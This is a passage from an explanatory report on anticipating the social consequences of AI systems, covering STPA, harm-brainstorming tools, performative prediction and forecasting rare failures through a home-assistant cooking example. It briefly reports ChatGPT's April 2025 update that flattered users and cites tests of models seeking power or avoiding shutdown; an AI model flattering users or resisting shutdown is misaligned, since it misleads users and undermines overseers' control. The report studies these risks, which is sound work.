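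Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where Nancy Leveson developed it for systems such as aircraft that can cause accidents even when no part has broken. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. They then take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe, before working out what might cause each one. If one of the losses is "the family loses an activity it values", the action "start dinner" gives these results:

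| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | Both parents are late and the children go hungry |
| The controller takes it when it causes harm | The assistant cooks on an evening when the family would have cooked together |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant starts at five, before anyone is home to decide |
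| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The assistant takes over for a busy fortnight and is still cooking in the spring |

The last row describes a way many families might lose the habit, and a team looking only for malfunctions would have little reason to consider it. The diagram would also show that the assistant receives meal ratings but no information about whether anyone can still cook. The method's weakness is that it depends on which losses the team names at the start. If nobody names the loss of cooking as one worth preventing, every cell in the table will be about hunger, fire and food poisoning.

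### Asking a language model for harms

A language model can list many possible effects in seconds. *AHA!* (short for "Anticipating Harms of AI"; Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that combines the groups of people an AI system could affect with common ways such systems go wrong, and turns each combination into the beginning of a short story. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the stories with possible harms.

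The researchers examined 4,113 harms generated for five uses of AI. People and the model together produced a more varied set than either did alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said they had found harms and affected groups they wouldn't have thought of. Some also worried that people using the tool would read through harms instead of thinking them up themselves.

Starting from misbehaviour can miss second-order effects. The home assistant makes good dinners on time, as the family asked, and the harm comes from its doing so. If every row in the grid is a kind of error, the team may never consider the loss of the family's cooking evenings. The team could add a row such as "the system works perfectly for five years".

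*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) gives developers similar help while they write instructions for a language model. Based on those instructions, it shows news reports about related AI incidents and offers editable suggestions of possible uses, affected people and harms. In a study of 42 people who build prototypes with language models, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using *Farsight*. They rated it as more useful than existing resources and said it encouraged them to think about users and look beyond immediate harms.

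This study provides some of the best available evidence for such tools because it tested what people could do afterwards without help. But it measured how well people identified plausible harms in a short exercise, and those harms may never occur.

The language model's suggestions may also narrow what people consider. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers 20 minutes to invent an AI product for other designers with help from chatbots and image generators. Each designer first picked one of ten values to build the product around. Most picked efficiency, and the researchers suspect that the tools' defaults shaped what the designers could imagine. The task may explain some of this, since efficiency is a natural choice for a product that helps people at work.

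Thirteen of the 18 designers accepted the AI system's suggestions too readily early on, because the suggestions sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the value they had picked. One later realised that this had made them feel they had explored the options thoroughly when they had not. Another designer built a concept around autonomy. It automatically checked whether colleagues' designs met company standards, but the sketch showed no way to overrule the checks. Designers who made themselves pause before accepting suggestions tended to add more notes about limits and possible conflicts to their sketches.

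The study had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that the tools made the concepts worse. The designers were also asking for ideas, and prompts about possible harms might produce more friction. Still, a team would be wise to write its own list of harms before it opens a chatbot, then use the model to look for gaps.

### What studies of designers have found

People who build technology seldom anticipate its consequences systematically unless something prompts them. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers from several fields for *"That's Important, but..."*. The researchers generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, mainly because they had no formal process for it and academic life rewards fast publication. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier set of workshops on touch technology in which experts tended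 to assume benefits, imagine a narrow range of affected people and treat risks as technical problems. The assistant's makers could easily do the same, and count it as time saved when people stop cooking.

Prompts to consider values and harms can change what designers make. In the toolkit study, Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues gave 12 designers a set of value and harm cards, a library of things AI can do, and a chart for placing two values against each other. The designers worked on a concept for about 45 minutes while explaining their thinking. One designer had planned a study aid that would suggest breaks whenever it detected stress, but restructured it after seeing that the plan took the choice away from the student.

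Another designer had planned a personalised neighbourhood feed for every resident. The chart led the designer to wonder whether residents who each saw a different feed would still be living in the neighbourhood together, and the revised concept included a feed shared by everyone. This is similar to the family's problem, because each resident would have been satisfied with a personal feed, but the residents would have had less in common.

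Designers who looked at harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who looked later. This seems to support early assessment, but the evidence is weak because the designers chose when to look at the cards, and those who looked early may have been more willing to revise anyway. Neither average is possible if the researchers counted whole revisions in a group of 12 people or fewer, so either they scored revisions in finer units or the figures contain an error.

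The study had no group working without the toolkit. Its briefs also mentioned values such as autonomy, well-being, inclusivity and trustworthiness, which may have prompted some revisions by themselves. In the earlier survey, 30 designers watched videos about the toolkit and rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7, but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Most were reluctant to leave their usual software for a separate website, so the researchers moved the toolkit into an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

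Wu and colleagues' workshops show that tracing consequences can reveal the loss of practice. The 24 participants were 6 potential users, 6 experts from fields such as law, psychology and dance, and 12 touch-technology researchers. They explored devices that could, for example, record an expert pianist's touch and guide a learner's hands. One of the main challenges was how to record such expertise without weakening apprenticeship. A learner who gets the technique from a recording may no longer spend years beside a teacher, much as the younger child no longer stands beside a parent at the stove. These workshops had no comparison group either, so the participants might have raised the same concern in an ordinary discussion.

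Together, these studies provide reasonable evidence that prompts lead designers to consider more effects and sometimes to change a concept. They provide much less evidence about whether the resulting products harm fewer people. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign teams to use a technique or work as usual, then follow their products after release.

### Paperwork, late timing and missing people

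Critics worry that organisations will treat an assessment as a form to complete. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is partly a product of the assessment, since the people who design the process decide what to count. What they count can then diverge from the harms people experience. A company could report for years that late dinners, wrong orders and leaked recordings were declining without ever noting that families had stopped eating together.

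The usual reply is that a poor assessment still gives outsiders something to dispute, as long as they can read it. Canada's rules are better than Europe's here because departments have to publish the results, while organisations covered by Article 27 send theirs to a regulator. EDRi also objects that the Omnibus lets companies disclose less when they decide that a system in a high-risk area is not itself high-risk. They still have to register the system but no longer have to give their reasons in the public entry, so outsiders will find it harder to challenge its exemption from the high-risk rules.

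Organisations can also improve the forms. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that Canada has repeatedly revised the assessment's criteria and scoring since the directive took effect in April 2019, and that the responsible team calls it a work in progress. Canada's police, employment and transport agencies are among those that have used the assessment. The revisions are evidence of effort, but they don't show that the assessments prevented any harm.

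Timing is a harder problem, because an organisation covered by Article 27 has often bought a finished system. It can limit or refuse the system's use, but can't easily redesign it. Jung and colleagues cite research showing that teams often can't fix ethical problems after they have trained and released a model, and say that researchers in the field now criticise themselves for offering solutions too late. The professionals who tried their method for comparing concepts were open to considering ethical risks at that stage, but said they don't often brainstorm new products, so it is unclear who would carry out the early assessment.

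An early assessment relies on guesses about how people will use the product, so it can't replace a later one. For the family's assistant, the team could do a short assessment when deciding whether it should take over dinner or help with preparation, and a fuller one after watching a few families use a prototype. The early assessment takes little work and can still change the main decision.

The people affected may be left out of an impact assessment, because none of the six elements in Article 27 requires an organisation to consult them, although the Act's preamble suggests that organisations could involve their representatives. In their workshops, Wu and colleagues had potential users go first, and the experts started from the users' ideas. This gave users some influence over the agenda, which they seldom have when a company asks them to comment on a finished design.

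Taking part in a consultation doesn't guarantee influence, however. If the younger child says she would miss cooking and the company thanks her and changes nothing, the consultation has mainly made the company look better. A company can reduce this risk by publishing what people told it, what it changed as a result and why it rejected the rest. It can also let people make some decisions themselves, as the family's rule about unanimous agreement does.

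Consulting people takes up their time, and they can misjudge what they will miss, as the family did. The company should still ask them, because they know things about their evenings that no designer does. It will probably get more reliable answers by asking about specific recent events, such as what happened in the kitchen last Tuesday, than by asking people to predict what they will miss.

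## Why some consequences cannot be forecast

The assistant's makers could complete every step of an impact assessment and still be surprised in the second year. Better workshops would prevent some surprises, but others have causes that no workshop can remove. The sociologist Robert K. Merton distinguished five causes of unanticipated consequences in his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. His list is still useful to designers because each cause calls for a different response.

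### Merton's five causes

| Cause | How it could catch the assistant's makers | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody knows how quickly a family loses the habit of eating together | Research, long trials and designs that people can undo |
| Error | Customers liked the last product that saved them time, so the team assumes they will like this one | Checking whether the old pattern applies to the new product |
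| Immediate interest | The team wants a good launch so badly that it doesn't look past the first month | Making somebody else responsible for the later months |
| Basic values | The team believes that sparing people effort is simply right, so it never asks what follows | Colleagues and customers who value other things |
| Self-defeating prediction | The company warns that families will stop cooking, and some start a weekly cooking night in response | Counting the warning as one of the things that changes behaviour |

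Merton thought it was often reasonable to act on partial knowledge, because finding things out takes time and energy that people also need for other purposes. His example of a self-defeating prediction was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate while workers grew poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the development Marx had predicted. If a warning about the assistant proves wrong because people acted on it, it has probably done some good.

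Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, but later writers (and Merton himself) often used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing. Suppose a product manager writes "families may cook together less" in the assessment and approves the release anyway. The manager anticipated the loss without intending it, so better forecasting would not help. Families would need a say in the decision, or a regulator who could read the assessment.

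Many consequences can be forecast only in part. OpenAI's testers gave it a vague warning before it released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. A rule letting testers delay a release would probably have helped more than a better forecast.

### Early ignorance and late rigidity

Even a careful team faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he writes, "control has become costly and slow".

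Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but change is difficult because so much else depends on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason why change is difficult. Groups form around a technology they have an interest in keeping, and they resist controls.

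The dilemma applies to software too, even though a company can change every copy of an assistant overnight, because people and businesses will have adapted to it. After five years with the cooking feature, builders may be selling flats with a single hotplate, local shops may have stopped stocking raw ingredients, and employers may expect parents to be available at six. The company could still switch the feature off in a minute, but families' evenings would then be much harder than they were before it existed.

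Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless and recommended making decisions that people can easily correct. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can repair quickly and cheaply. An off switch therefore isn't enough, because a decision is hard to correct if the loss it causes takes a year to show, however easily the company can reverse the software.

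Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect most of his remedies. These include keeping several technical options available, choosing technologies that still perform well when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For the assistant, that might mean letting households keep different versions, so that some families would still cook if the main version turned out badly.

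Croy objects that reversibility takes resources, and that a developer has to decide how many to commit. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. The advice to keep options open has a similar flaw. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so a developer has to judge how many good ones will remain, which takes some foresight.

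Croy concludes, more moderately, that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a petrol car in 1908, because by 1990 they had lived with cars for decades. He recommends that developers pursue some designs that are easy to correct, but he doesn't require every design to be. The home assistant is closer to the electric car, since people have already seen how ready meals, dishwashers and television changed family evenings.

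### When people adapt to the system

Suppose the makers learn from last year's calendars that an empty Friday evening usually means a family is free to go out. The assistant starts booking outings on empty Fridays. Parents who want a quiet night soon learn to write "busy" in the calendar, and an empty Friday no longer means what it did. The pattern was real, but it held only until the assistant began acting on it.

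The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a new government policy can break the patterns in past data used to forecast its effects, because those patterns can depend on what people expect the government to do. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, past data might show that unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises. But if a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers may come to expect higher prices and adjust wages to match, so firms hire no more people than before.

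*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) states this problem mathematically for machine learning. It calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the data that people produce while the model θ is in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if

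no other model has a lower average error on D(θ*)

A company that retrains a stable model on the data gathered during its use gets the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a home assistant that predicts, on busy evenings, how likely families are to want it to cook. The higher its prediction, the earlier it starts preparing, and the more awkward it is to say no. Suppose that

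share of families that accept = 70% + 0.2 × (prediction − 50%)

The company starts with a neutral prediction of 50% and then retrains the model every month on what families did.

| Month | Prediction | Share that accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 74% |
| 3 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

Each round of retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining gap, so the model settles quickly. At 75%, the prediction matches behaviour exactly and the company's accuracy reports look perfect. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable when the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. But five of those 75 percentage points come only from the assistant's confidence. To detect this effect, the company would need data from homes where the assistant makes no early preparations.

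The company could reduce its error slightly by moving away from the stable prediction. Taking families' reactions into account, it would minimise its average squared error by predicting about 83%, although only about 77% of families would then accept. The error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183. This prediction overstates demand, but it pushes more families towards the same answer, which makes their choices easier to predict. A developer who rewards accuracy alone can therefore create a small incentive to make people more uniform.

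Sometimes no stable prediction exists. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one-half and 1 whenever it is lower. Traffic on a bridge could work this way. If a traffic app forecasts a jam, drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear, but if the app forecasts a clear road, they all use the bridge and it jams. Retraining the app each day on the previous day's traffic would then produce forecasts that are always wrong, alternating between 1 (a jam) and 0 (a clear road) indefinitely.

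Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly people's behaviour shifts when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast the function's slope can change. Put simply, people must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. If any of the conditions fails, retraining can cycle without settling on a stable model. When the conditions hold and the response is weak, the stable model is also close to the one with the lowest error. To test the theory, the researchers started with real data and simulated how loan applicants would adjust their details to get a better score.

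Later work relaxes the conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that when people respond strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute, so it uses a mixture, in which the company picks at random among several models. On the bridge, a forecast of 50% clears the road and a forecast of 49% fills it. If the app chooses between the two by coin toss, the road will jam on half of all days, and no fixed forecast would have been noticeably more accurate over the same days. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports that stable mixtures are always achievable, and that under the conditions of the early work a mixture can be turned into a single stable model.

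The original theory's weakest assumption for second-order effects is that a model always produces the same response, whenever the company uses it. A family that has just installed the assistant can still cook, but after a year of the assistant taking over, it may have lost the skill. The family would then respond differently to the same model, and the curve that led to 75% would have shifted.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for a stable point. It cites research by the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo on the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options. Traders who used the formula brought prices closer to it, so the model "made itself true". The paper concludes that institutions should stay involved with a system for as long as people use it. The criticism is partly fair, because stability shows only that a forecast agrees with the world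 it helped to create, and families might dislike that world. But a company can still use the theory to learn that its monthly retraining will never settle, which institutional involvement alone would not reveal.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Some consequences are too rare to show up in testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, but a billion conversations at that rate would contain about 300,000 failures.

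| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures that rate allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, and it would occur about 10,000 times in a billion conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so a developer who tests 10,000 versions of the same question learns much less than the formula suggests.

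Developers can get more information from each test by estimating how likely a query is to produce a dangerous answer. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one in one attempt out of ten thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. The researchers estimate it for each test query, then extrapolate from the ten highest estimates to the highest probability likely to turn up in a much larger set of queries.

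The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern in the tail:

−log(highest elicitation probability) falls as a power of the number of queries

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) probability of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could use this trend to predict bad answers before seeing any.

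Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's models, mainly with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all combinations of query-set sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been very large in relative terms, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

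For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the chance that the model would write a specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. It also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid a shutdown, but a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in open-ended work.

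The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test set, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion conversations would mean covering a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the pattern would continue that far, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive. They also assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, though they acknowledge that attackers may change their approach once they see how a model responds and that ordinary users may find new uses for it. Larger samples don't solve this adaptation problem.

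The method also needs somebody to define the bad behaviour beforehand. It could estimate how often the home assistant would give dangerous advice about a gas leak, but it couldn't forecast that the family's cooking evenings would end, because no single reply that year was a failure.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some old forecasts about AI have been impressive. Croy quotes one from 1979, in which Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who developed early teaching programs, expected that by 2020 "or shortly thereafter" students would learn through intimate dialogue with a sophisticated computer tutor. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so he was right about the technology and nearly right about the date.

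But the forecast described the tutor and what it would do for students. It did not include the possibility that practising with a chatbot could lower exam marks, as it did in the Turkish experiment. It is also one success among many forecasts, and people tend to remember the successes.

Other forecasts have done worse. Estimates made in 2013 and 2023 identified different kinds of work as most exposed to automation, though perhaps partly because their methods differed. Most of the researchers in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey wrongly predicted the direction of a chatbot's influence, even though the effect they were predicting appeared within one session. Forecasting the next five years of family life is surely harder.

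Wu and colleagues cite research in which even expert researchers struggled to foresee the broader social effects of technology. They also describe a review of publications about the future in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Most of those publications briefly extrapolated from current technology and paid little attention to long chains of consequences.

Lists of harms can also miss the effects of combining systems. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), who work at Pinterest, examine what happens when a platform adds generative models to an older recommender. They argue that existing lists need extending because some harms come from the combination and are therefore harder for developers to anticipate. They add that some harms may persist despite well-meant attempts to prevent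 them, or even result from those attempts. The paper classifies harms and gives illustrative examples, but doesn't measure how often the harms occur. ChatGPT's flattering update fits the argument about combinations, because each of its changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Researchers seldom seem to score old forecasts of AI's social effects against later incidents. This is a serious gap, and studies of anticipation tools do not fill it. A company could start to fill it by keeping its dated assessments and checking them after two years, including the entries that turned out to be wrong.

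### Predicting the kind of effect

Despite this record, designers have reason to keep forecasting, because a forecast can be useful without giving the size or date of an effect. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that people can avoid big mistakes by knowing about a class of similar decisions, even if they know little about the technology in front of them.

| Case | What people could have expected | What they could not have known |
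|---|---|---|
| Students who practise with a chatbot | Students learn less if something else does the work | That exam marks would be 17% lower, or that teacher-designed hints would prevent the loss |
| The ChatGPT update of April 2025 | Training on users' approval can reward flattery | That this set of changes would make the flattery severe |
| A family whose assistant cooks every night | Skills and habits fade without use | Whether this takes six months or three years, and whether the family will mind |

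The middle column is enough to decide what to measure. A company that expects cooking skill to fade can test it every few months without knowing how fast it will fade.

However, knowing a mechanism isn't always enough to predict the direction of the overall effect. The researchers in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey had good reason to expect flattery to entrench people's views, but the chatbots also raised considerations that people had overlooked, and these seem to have mattered more. Designers can often list the mechanisms in advance, but they usually have to measure the combined effect.

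A reversible design helps more when the designer can foresee less. Suppose that having an AI system take over dinner completely is worth 10 points to most families but −30 to the one in five that it harms. A reversible design leaves two evenings a week for the family to cook, so nobody loses the skill. It is worth 8 points to most families and −5 to those the takeover would have harmed, because they notice the problem and switch back. Doing nothing is worth 0. The table shows the average value per family if the company always picks the best available option.

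| Quality of the forecast for each family | Takeover or nothing | With the reversible design as a third option | Gain from having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| No forecast | 2.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

A company that has no forecast of which families are vulnerable does best by giving everyone the reversible design. If it could identify every vulnerable family, it would never need that design, because it would take over dinner where that was welcome and leave the others alone.

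Croy's objection still applies, because these figures rely on guesses about how common and how bad the harm is, but the guesses can be rough. With no forecast for individual families, the reversible design beats a full takeover whenever the harm affects more than about 7% of them. If it affects one family in five, the reversible design is still better even if its value to the other families drops from 8 points to 4. The designer only needs to know that the risk isn't negligible and that the safeguard doesn't remove most of the benefit.

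The −5 is the figure most likely to be wrong. It depends on families noticing the loss while they can still cook, and on restarting being easy. Cooking two evenings a week makes both more likely, since a family that still cooks on Tuesdays and Sundays can compare those evenings with the others and already has ingredients in the house.
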